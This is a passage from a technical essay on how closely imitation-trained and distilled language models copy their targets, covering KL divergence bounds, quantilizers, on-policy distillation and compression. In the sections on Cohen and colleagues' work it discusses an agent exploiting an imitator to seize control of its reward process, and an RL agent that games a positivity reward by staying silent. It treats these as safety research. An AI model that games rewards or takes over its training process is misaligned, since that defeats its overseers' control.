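Amplification also repeats the distillation, so each model learns from a system that contains the previous one. KL divergences can't simply be added along such a chain, because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, but TV distances can. Suppose that in every round, the new model is within a TV distance of s of the system it copies on every question. If each model merely copied the previous one, the final model's TV distance from the original would be at most s times the number of rounds.

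In amplification, the person consults the previous model m times per question, and each consultation may go wrong. Let e_i be the largest distance, on any question, between the model after round i and the model that perfect copying in every round would have produced. Replacing the perfect model's answers with the actual model's, one call at a time, changes the combined system's answer by at most m·e_{i−1}. Copying that system adds up to s, so

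e_i ≤ s + m·e_{i−1}

With s at 0.001 and five subquestions per question, the limits grow as follows.

| Round | Limit on TV, plain copying | Limit on TV, amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.006 | none |

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.000002 nats per answer ensures that s is at most 0.001. Even with copies that good, the guarantee ends at the sixth round.

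These worst-case limits assume that any wrong reply to a subquestion spoils the final answer, but a person who cross-checks the replies may catch most mistakes. If a wrong reply changes the final answer with probability at most 0.1, the multiplier falls from 5 to 0.5, and the distance never exceeds 0.002 over any number of rounds. So how much the distance can grow over many rounds depends largely on whether each mistake spoils, on average, more or less than one answer at the next level up. Cross-checking is likely to be least reliable on the tasks amplification is meant for, which are too large for one person to judge.

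## What difference does the direction of the KL divergence make?

Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound on total variation for both directions of the KL divergence, but the two directions give very different guarantees about rare acts. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), mainly penalizes omissions, and is infinite if the imitator never does something that the target sometimes does. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), mainly penalizes additions, and is infinite if the imitator ever does something that the target never does.

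The direction matters most when the imitator can't match its target exactly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who avoids a tree by steering left or right equally often. Suppose the car's position as it passes the tree follows a mix of two bell curves in equal parts, centred 3 metres to either side of the tree, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The imitator can produce only one bell curve.

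The curve with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred on the tree and has a standard deviation of 3.16 metres. The curve with the lowest reverse KL is very close to one of the target's two peaks.

| Imitator's curve | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Passes within 1 metre of the tree's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on the tree | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
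| Narrow, centred 3 metres to one side | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2.3% |

The driver comes within a metre of the tree 2.3 per cent of the time. If the imitator's standard deviation is fixed at 1 metre, the curve with the lowest forward KL is still centred on the tree, and the imitator comes within a metre of it 68 per cent of the time. Ke and colleagues prefer reverse KL for tasks like this, because one safe route is enough. But the narrow curve that reverse KL favours would simulate traffic poorly, since every car would pass on the same side.

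### How likely a rare act can become

The two-outcome divergence kl(p, q) from the proof of Pinsker's inequality gives an exact limit for any single act. If the target performs the act with probability p and the imitator with probability q, the forward KL is at least kl(p, q) and the reverse KL is at least kl(q, p). If the target never performs the act, p is zero and kl(0, q) is −ln(1 − q), so a forward KL of ε limits q to at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is just under 1 per cent when ε is 0.01 nats. In the same case, q must be zero if the reverse KL is finite.

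The table gives the highest probability the imitator can have for other values of p. The last column is for an imitator that is never more than twice as likely as its target to give any particular response.

| Target's probability | Forward KL of 0.01 nats | Reverse KL of 0.01 nats | Q at most twice P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 0.08% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.16% | 2 in a million |
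| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.82% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 57% | 57% | 100% |

Reverse KL gives much weaker protection when the target's probability is tiny but not zero. An act that the target performs once in a billion responses can be about 800,000 times as likely under the imitator, because a rare act adds only about q·[ln(q/p) − 1] to the reverse KL and the logarithm grows slowly. Making the act a thousand times rarer under the target adds only 6.9q nats. This case matters for language models because they normally compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every possible token a probability above zero.

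Forward KL gives the stronger guarantee against omissions. Suppose the target tells users to see a doctor in almost 1 per cent of its responses. An imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats might never give that advice, but one with a forward KL of 0.01 nats must give it in at least about 0.16 per cent of its responses.

A rare harmful act hardly changes the loss. If an imitator performs a harmful act once in a million responses, where its target never would, and otherwise copies the target exactly, its expected loss is −ln(1 − 10^−6), or about a millionth of a nat, higher than a perfect copy's. If the loss on individual responses has a standard deviation of 1 nat, a test set needs a trillion responses before the standard error of the average loss is that small. An imitator that gives a million responses a day would perform the act about once a day. The reverse KL is infinite because the target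 never performs the act. But if the target performed it once in a trillion responses, the reverse KL would be only about 0.000013 nats.

### Capping the ratio

If the imitator is never more than N times as likely as its target to give any response, then no event is more than N times as likely under the imitator as under the target. As long as harm is never negative, the imitator's average harm is also at most N times the target's, even when harm is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example based on Kwa and colleagues' construction, the target's average harm was 2, and imitators with a tiny reverse KL averaged about 202. With N = 2, the imitator's average would be at most 4.

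A cap of N also limits the reverse KL to ln N. For a cap of 2, this limit is 0.69 nats, far more than the 0.01 in the table. The cap therefore constrains common acts less than a reverse KL of 0.01 does, although it constrains rare acts much more.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, developed at the research institute MIRI, is an AI design with a cap of this kind. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The design is meant to avoid the extreme actions that a system might take to maximize its score. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

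Taylor's *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the cap to KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α from the imitator to the target is

ln[Σ Q(y)^α · P(y)^(1−α)] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the reverse KL. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio Q/P of the imitator's probability to the target's. If the target performs an act once in a billion responses, a bound of 0.01 nats lets the imitator perform it with a probability of up to 0.08 per cent at order 1, about 3 in a million at order 2, and 1.01 in a billion at infinite order. Taylor considers an agent that tries to get a high score while keeping its Rényi divergence from a base distribution low, such as a model of what a human would do. At infinite order, this agent is a quantilizer.

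Tests on samples can't establish a cap on the probability ratio, because the largest ratio may belong to a response that was never sampled. A quantilizer's design caps the ratio, but only relative to the distribution it draws from. If that distribution comes from a model that imitates people, the cap does not limit how much more likely the quantilizer is than those people to take a given act.

### Staying close to an imitator

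This problem often arises when developers train a model by reward and penalize its divergence from the original model, or base. The base has itself only learned to imitate human writing, and developers hope that a new model close to the base will also stay close to what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers can't rely on this, because the two divergences are taken in the wrong directions. Imitation training can make KL(people‖base) small, and the penalty can make KL(new model‖base) small, but safety requires a small KL(new model‖people), which does not follow from the other two.

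Their proof is a counterexample. Suppose people never perform a certain act, the base model performs it with probability 0.005, and the new model is an exact copy of the base. Then KL(people‖base) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and KL(new model‖base) is zero, but KL(new model‖people) is infinite. For any positive limit on the first two divergences, a small enough probability for the act keeps both within the limit while the third stays infinite, so KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, even approximately.

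Training by reward makes this worse, because it can find and amplify the base model's errors. If the base model does something with probability p, a new model can do it every time with a KL divergence from the base of as little as −ln p. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the new model to always do something that the base does once in 22,026 responses, even if people would never do it.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such a model has many opportunities in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act and updates the weights on records of human behaviour. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial weight. For any hypothesis, there is an altered version that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts a strategy that earns nearly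 the highest possible reward. Updating on the records doesn't change the relative weights of the two versions, because the event isn't in the records. If the alteration adds Δ bits to the program, the altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

Once the event happens, an agent can adopt the strategy with a total divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it follows the strategy afterwards. If Δ is 30, for example, the divergence is about 21 nats. This is dangerous if the strategies that earn nearly the highest reward are harmful, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. Cohen and colleagues think it is plausible that they are harmful for a capable enough agent.

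More human data helps very little. As the records grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, even if the base imitated people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward, so with a limit of 0.01 it could take a catastrophic action 1 per cent of the time. They prefer to keep the KL penalty and replace the base with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain and, with high probability, never gives an action more probability than the person would.

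Nobody can run the ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a pupil in a chat, and an agent trained by reward played the schoolteacher. The agent's reward was higher when the pupil's replies sounded more positive. The agent's design guaranteed that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole 256-token chat stayed within a budget, which was 20 nats in three experiments and 10 nats in four. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

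With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the chat. With 10 nats, it could only partly enforce the silence. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of chats, it chose Mixtral's schoolteacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent.

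Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a pupil. They infer that the 10-nat agent diverges by more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text, although they couldn't measure this. In longer chats with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, even though the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to consider the divergence of the whole chat rather than the average per token.

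The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show while keeping the KL divergence small. It does not test the claim that strategies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they are optimal. The behaviour in the experiment, an unhelpful silence, is also far from a catastrophe. In both the theory and the experiment, the danger comes from training by reward on top of the imitator. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's later view that imitation alone is probably existentially safe.

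### Imitators too weak to copy their target

An imitator may also be unable to do what its target does. Paul Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95 per cent of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5 per cent. A robot that learns to imitate the person needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

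By most definitions of the best imitation, a robot that can't stack the blocks quickly should fail every time, even though the user wants it to stack them slowly. If it always fails, its reverse KL is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, its reverse KL is infinite, because the person never does that. Forward KL is infinite for any robot that can't stack quickly, so it doesn't distinguish slow stacking from failure. If the robot has a small, fixed chance of stacking quickly by luck, forward KL is finite, but it is lowest when the robot fails the rest of the time.

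Christiano concludes that a real imitator isn't guaranteed to avoid doing things its user wouldn't do. Its behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it can't match. In iterated amplification, where one model has to reproduce the joint work of a person and many copies, the imitator could easily face a target it can't match, as the robot does.

Imitation can also fail when a second model judges whether behaviour looks human. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, but the AI player can't learn to. If the judge learns that anyone who collects a star is human, the AI player may spend its time trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

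As a remedy, Christiano suggests in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person adapt too. The person always completes the task but tries to do it the way the AI would, while the AI tries to look like the person. In the video game, the person would stop collecting stars. This works only if both can do the task in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they share no way of moving, even though each can move. The person also has to understand what the judge has learned, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

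A cap on the ratio can prevent success just as it prevents harm. In Taylor's example, a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the human way, so a model trained to imitate how the human fills in the puzzle rarely solves it. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer that picks from its top 1 per cent will succeed at most 1 per cent of the time. A Rényi divergence of lower order leaves more room to find the solution, but it also allows some ways of filling in the puzzle to be much more likely than under the human model. There is then little assurance that the AI is solving the puzzle in a human way. Taylor suggests that something like meeting halfway may be necessary.

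### Training students on their own responses

Reverse KL is now common in distillation, where a developer has access to the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher evaluates them. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the recent language models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or closely related methods.

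Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 report *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it gives each of the student's tokens. The reward for a token is ln P minus ln Q, where P is the teacher's probability for that token and Q is the student's. Averaged over the student's choices, this is minus the reverse KL at that position. The teacher can evaluate a whole response in one pass, which is much faster than writing one.

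The rewards can show where a response went wrong. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, but the right answer was zero because the ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab's version rewards each token without accounting for its effect on later ones, so it does not exactly minimise the reverse KL of the whole response.

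Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 examples of another model's reasoning, after which the model solved 60 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised this to 70 per cent. The lab estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million examples, and 9 to 30 times as much computing, to reach the same score, but this estimate extends a trend well beyond the data.

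Reverse KL gives no signal about responses that the student never writes, so it can't teach the student any of the teacher's useful methods that the student never tries. The first stage of training, which uses forward KL on recorded responses, has to introduce those methods.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because, it says, a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher. This is true on average, but not for rare acts. Even when reverse KL from a softmax teacher is very low, the student can be hundreds of thousands of times as likely as the teacher to perform some of them. Training can also miss rare acts. If the student gives four responses to each of 77,000 prompts, an act it performs once in a million responses has a 73 per cent chance of never appearing in them.

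Liu and colleagues, whose example of two students showed how training on a student's own output can fail, also study how much data reverse-KL distillation needs. If the teacher provides only its probability for the token the student chose, as in Thinking Machines Lab's version, the student may need far more data than if the teacher provides its whole distribution. Suppose the teacher gives one of 1,000 tokens most of the probability. A student that tries the tokens in random order will need about 500 attempts on average to find it, whereas a single response from the teacher would probably contain it.

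Liu and colleagues prove that a student can achieve a low reverse KL by learning from the teacher's responses, without writing any itself. It needs only the teacher's probability for each token in those responses, and the guarantee is comparable to the best one with the teacher's full distributions. But the result assumes a cap on how many times more likely any response can be under a candidate student than under the teacher, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the logarithm of that cap. Their method also differs from the usual training procedures.

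### Does the contrast hold for language models?

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that the contrast suggested by the driver example does not carry over to language models. The idea that forward KL spreads a student's probability too widely while reverse KL concentrates it on one kind of response depends on the student having a single peak, but a softmax can give any set of probabilities to the next token. They show that training on either divergence stops changing the student's token scores only when its probabilities equal the teacher's. In small simulations, students trained with either direction matched the teacher's distribution after about 200 passes over the data.

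The two directions did differ early in training. Forward KL first corrected the tokens that the teacher considered likely, and reverse KL the unlikely ones. Neither was consistently better in the paper's tests with real models, which measured how much the students' responses overlapped with reference answers. On one set of instructions, forward KL scored 23.5 and reverse KL 22.6 with a small GPT-2 student, but forward KL scored 22.2 and reverse KL 24.0 with a larger TinyLLaMA student.

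The argument assumes that the student can match the teacher at every position and that training continues until it does. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) reply in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* that neither assumption usually holds for a small student with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In their experiments, students had an average confidence of 0.91 with reverse KL and 0.75 with forward KL. The share of distinct word pairs in their responses, a measure of variety, was 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.755 with forward KL.

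Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to how reverse KL treats the tokens other than the correct one. Reverse KL multiplies the mismatch among those tokens by the total probability the student gives them. The student can reduce this term by matching the teacher better or by becoming more confident in the correct token. The push towards higher confidence continues even after the student's probability for the correct token equals the teacher's.

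Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, help to reconcile these results. Both directions push the student's parameters in nearly the same way when it is close to the teacher, and differ only when it is far away, either because it can't match the teacher or because training has just begun.

Zucchet and Linderman prove that when training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy on the training data exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining KL. At the optimum, multiplying all the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities by a number slightly above 1 can't change the loss to first order, so −ln Q must have the same average over the teacher's tokens as over the student's. The first average is the loss and the second is the student's entropy. The wide curve in the driver example follows the same rule, with an entropy 0.46 nats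 above the target's.

The rule held closely for OLMo 2, a set of open language models of several sizes. The rule suggests that models trained this way tend to give too much probability to text unlike their training data, as LeBrun and colleagues found with their artificial language. But it can't show how large the error is. In the earlier coin example, the model's entropy equals its loss whether the coins are fair or biased.

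Zucchet and Linderman also tested whether the lower entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL or from training on the student's own responses. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using every combination of KL direction and response source. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, regardless of the response source. Training on the student's own responses raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as that of KL direction. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

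Which direction works better depends on the purpose. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL after distilling a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL has a natural advantage in this comparison because cross-entropy measures the same kind of error.

Variety also matters on hard problems with several possible solutions. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that 18.5 per cent of a teacher's tokens on competition mathematics came at positions with an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8 per cent for a student trained with reverse KL. When they added forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain, the share of problems that students solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4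 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest student gaining most.

A loss of variety can compound when the teacher is a version of the student. In one experiment by Zucchet and Linderman, the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that was also given extra information about the task. This information made the teacher's responses less varied. Reverse KL made the student's responses less varied still, and the teacher was then updated from that student. The student's entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

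## What does a small average say about any single input?

A divergence of 0.01 nats per question, in either direction, is an average over the query distribution, so the imitator may do far worse on some questions than on others. Suppose one question in 10,000 to a medical help desk describes an emergency. Because KL divergence is never negative, these questions contribute at most 0.01 nats to the overall average, so their own average can be as high as 0.01/0.0001, or 100 nats. In general, if the average divergence is ε, inputs with total probability δ can have an average divergence of up to ε/δ, which is a form of Markov's inequality.

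An imitator can fail almost completely on such a class with a KL divergence far below 100 nats. If the target always tells people in an emergency to call an ambulance, and the imitator does so once in a thousand times, the forward KL on these questions is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 nats to the overall average. An average of 0.01 nats would be consistent with this failure even if one question in 700 described an emergency.

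If the average divergence is ε, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction ε/t of inputs can have a divergence of t or more, so a small average does guarantee a small divergence on most inputs. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the total variation distance (TV) on an input can reach 0.9 only if the divergence there is at least 1.66 nats. With an average of 0.01 nats, at most 0.6 per cent of inputs can have a TV that large. Markov's inequality doesn't identify these inputs, though, and random testing may take a long time to find them. The chance that n random queries all miss a class of inputs with probability δ is about e^(−nδ), so it takes about 3/δ queries to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the class at least once.

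| Share of queries in the class | Highest average divergence in the class, if the overall average is 0.01 nats | Random queries for a 95% chance of meeting the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 nats | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 nats | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 million nats | 3 billion |

A developer who thinks of emergencies in advance can write a few hundred emergency questions and test the imitator on those instead of on random queries. The large numbers in the last column apply to classes that nobody thought of.

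### When the questions change

People may use an imitator on different questions from the ones it trained on. Let D be the old query distribution and D′ the new one, and suppose no input is more than C times as likely under D′ as under D. Then

average under D′ = Σ D′(x)·KL(x) ≤ C · Σ D(x)·KL(x) = Cε

where KL(x) is the divergence on input x. This is the reasoning behind the factor of ten in the earlier example of a person who makes 100 calls to a model.

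For long inputs, C can be very large even when the change looks small. If a document has 100 sentences written independently of one another, and some versions of each sentence become 1.1 times as likely, some documents become 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely, and an average of 0.01 nats could rise to 138 nats. C is even larger if an operator sends the same 200-token prompt every time. At the 2.56 nats per token that Zhong and colleagues measured on short stories, a given text of that length has a probability of about e^−500, so C is about e^500. An attacker who searches for the worst input and sends only that one has the same effect.

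C is infinite if the new distribution includes any input that the old one never produces, such as a question about a drug that came onto the market after training. That input has zero weight in the old average, so the imitator could respond to it in any way without changing the average. It may still respond well, since experience shows that neural networks often generalise to questions that resemble their training data, but the divergence gives no further reason to expect this.

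### A few tokens can decide the outcome

A small average over tokens can also include a large value at one token. If the average is 0.01 nats per token and a response has 1,000 tokens, all 10 nats may fall on a single token, perhaps the one where an agent tidying a server writes "delete" instead of "keep".

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to count the tokens that matter. They compared base language models with the assistants trained from them. The assistant wrote a response, and at each position they checked how the base model ranked the assistant's token. With Llama 2, the base model ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first. In three pairs of models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

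Many of these shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a reply, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the training mainly teaches style. But the shifted tokens also included "sorry" and "cannot", which begin refusals. When someone asks for help with a crime, a word like that can determine whether the model helps or refuses. The share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the training changed the model's behavior.

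More recent training also shifts other kinds of token. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on reasoning problems and found shifted tokens closely tied to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) swapped such tokens between models to test whether those tokens cause the difference in results. They used Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training had hardly changed the next-token distribution at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for the other. The team had one model write each response, with the other choosing the token wherever their distributions differed by more than a threshold. The table gives results on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and the average number of tokens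 per response that the swap changed.

| Model that writes | Model that supplies the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First trained version (SimpleRL) | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original | Second trained version (DAPO) | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

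So a copy of SimpleRL that differed from it at only about one token in 20 could lose two thirds of its correct answers. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader might have considered many of them interchangeable with the originals. The experiment swapped tokens at positions where the divergence was high, so it doesn't show that a small average divergence can do this much damage. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, which suggests most responses depended on several tokens.

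Sometimes a single token determines whether an answer is right. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely one significantly changes the outcome of the text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from a small Llama model solving school mathematics problems. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the person whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the model's tendency to choose common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, counted everyone and got the right answer. In another example, a full stop led the model to leave out a number it needed, and in the third, the word "The" did the same. In all three, the model had already ranked the better token second or third.

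Forking tokens are hard to find from probabilities alone. Researchers often look for positions where the model is uncertain, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the uncertainty may only be between wordings, such as "company" and "company's". The paper instead substitutes each candidate token, has the model finish the text several times, and checks whether the results change. A developer could run the same test on an imitator and its target to learn which of their differences affect the outcome.

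### How often copies disagree with their originals

Researchers have measured disagreement directly for two kinds of copy, students trained by distillation and compressed versions of a model.

In distillation, a student often fails to match its teacher exactly, even when it could. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* trained image classifiers to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a student with the teacher's parameters would have matched it perfectly. The student and teacher gave the same top answer on only 77 per cent of new images, with an average divergence of 0.84 nats. Even on the training images, they agreed only 79 per cent of the time after 300 passes over the data and 83 per cent after 5,000.

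The researchers traced this to the training process, which settled on a poor solution. When they started the student from a mixture of 37.5 per cent teacher parameters and 62.5 per cent random ones, it agreed with the teacher on nearly 100 per cent of the training data. This matters for guarantees such as Foster and colleagues', which assume that training finds the candidate with the lowest loss. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits, students with enough examples agreed with their teachers more than 99 per cent of the time.

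*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports that, on two sets of arithmetic word problems, the student models that agreed more with their teachers tended to solve fewer.

Compressed models start out much closer to their originals. The most common method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent in most cases, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse.

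The flips in the two directions roughly cancelled. This is surprising, because a random change to a multiple-choice answer should make a right answer wrong more often than it makes a wrong one right. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. In one compressed version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5.0 per cent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

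Unlike accuracy, the KL divergence tracked the flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on one large benchmark. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals, counting how often their most probable next tokens differed on the same text. The fraction of positions where they differed was nearly equal to the average TV per token, with a median ratio of 1.05. If the average TV is 0.02, for example, the copy's first choice usually differs at about 2 per cent of positions.

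The conversion from KL is less stable. For small changes to a given model on a given kind of text, the flip rate is roughly a constant times √KL, but the constant ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token could therefore mean 13 to 57 changed choices per 1,000 tokens, mainly because the same average divergence can be spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few. If every token diverges by 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the average TV at 0.071. If 1 per cent of tokens diverge by 1 nat and the rest by zero, the average KL is the same, but the bound falls to 0.0071. On mathematics problems, where models are nearly certain of most tokens, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence.

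Felicio also proves a worst-case bound. A copy can change the first choice at a position only if the TV there is at least half the original's margin. By Markov's inequality, the flip rate is therefore at most

(share of positions with a margin below h) + 2·(average TV)/h

for any positive h. No copy exceeded this bound, and the median copy reached only 16 per cent of it. Compression apparently disturbs a model in much the same way as random noise, without concentrating on the positions where a small change would flip a choice. That is good news for compression, but it need not hold for other copies. Felicio did not test distillation, and advises checking the conversion for fine-tuned models instead of assuming it.

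The number of flips doesn't determine how much accuracy changes either. Two methods of pruning, or deleting parameters, produced the same divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate when applied to one Google model and tested on school mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same separation between how much a copy changes and whether it gets worse. They compared 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores. Among the versions closest to the original, below 0.064 nats for one model and 0.027 for the other, they found no significant relationship. In that range, the divergence still correlated with the number of problems on which a copy and its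 original differed in correctness, strongly for one model and moderately for the other, but it poorly predicted which of the two was right.

Measuring the divergence separately for each programming problem helped only a little. It was 8 to 22 per cent higher on problems that a copy failed than on those it passed. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, the copy with the lower divergence on that problem was the one that solved it only 42 to 49 per cent of the time. Nikolić and colleagues count this against KL because they want to predict benchmark scores. For a user who wants the original's behaviour, an answer that changes from wrong to right is also a departure, so it is useful to know how much the copy and the original disagree.

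### When averages are enough

One reply is that a few bad inputs are acceptable if none of them can do much harm. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose a help desk uses an imitator to answer 10,000 questions a day and retrains it every week. If a new kind of question starts to make up 1 per cent of the total, and the imitator gets them all wrong, it will give about 700 wrong answers before the next retraining. That may be tolerable if the questions are about opening hours. The developer doesn't have to anticipate the new questions, because they enter the training data as they arrive.

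Christiano's formal version has three quantities. The most that any single decision can matter is ρ, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. The delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves well, to be at most a constant times

ρ·k·√T

If ρ is $1, k is 1,000 and the constant is 1, the limit for a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 per decision. This guarantees nothing, because no decision can cost more than $1 anyway. For 100 million decisions the limit is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision keeps shrinking because √T grows more slowly than T. But if one decision can cost $10 million, the limit for 100 million decisions is $1 million per decision.

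Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for training with convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for them. The argument also needs a training signal that measures how good current decisions are, so an imitator's target must keep answering a sample of the current questions.

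Christiano proposes the low-stakes case as a subproblem to solve first, and leaves catastrophes for separate work. The low-stakes assumption excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, since retraining would then come too late. He adds that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous, because things might get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

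### An imitator that asks for help

For high-stakes decisions, a different approach is to build an imitator that recognises unfamiliar situations and hands them back to its target. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator of this kind that learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets. The paper calls the target the demonstrator.

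The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, hypotheses that gave that action a high probability gain weight relative to the others. At each step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the total weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

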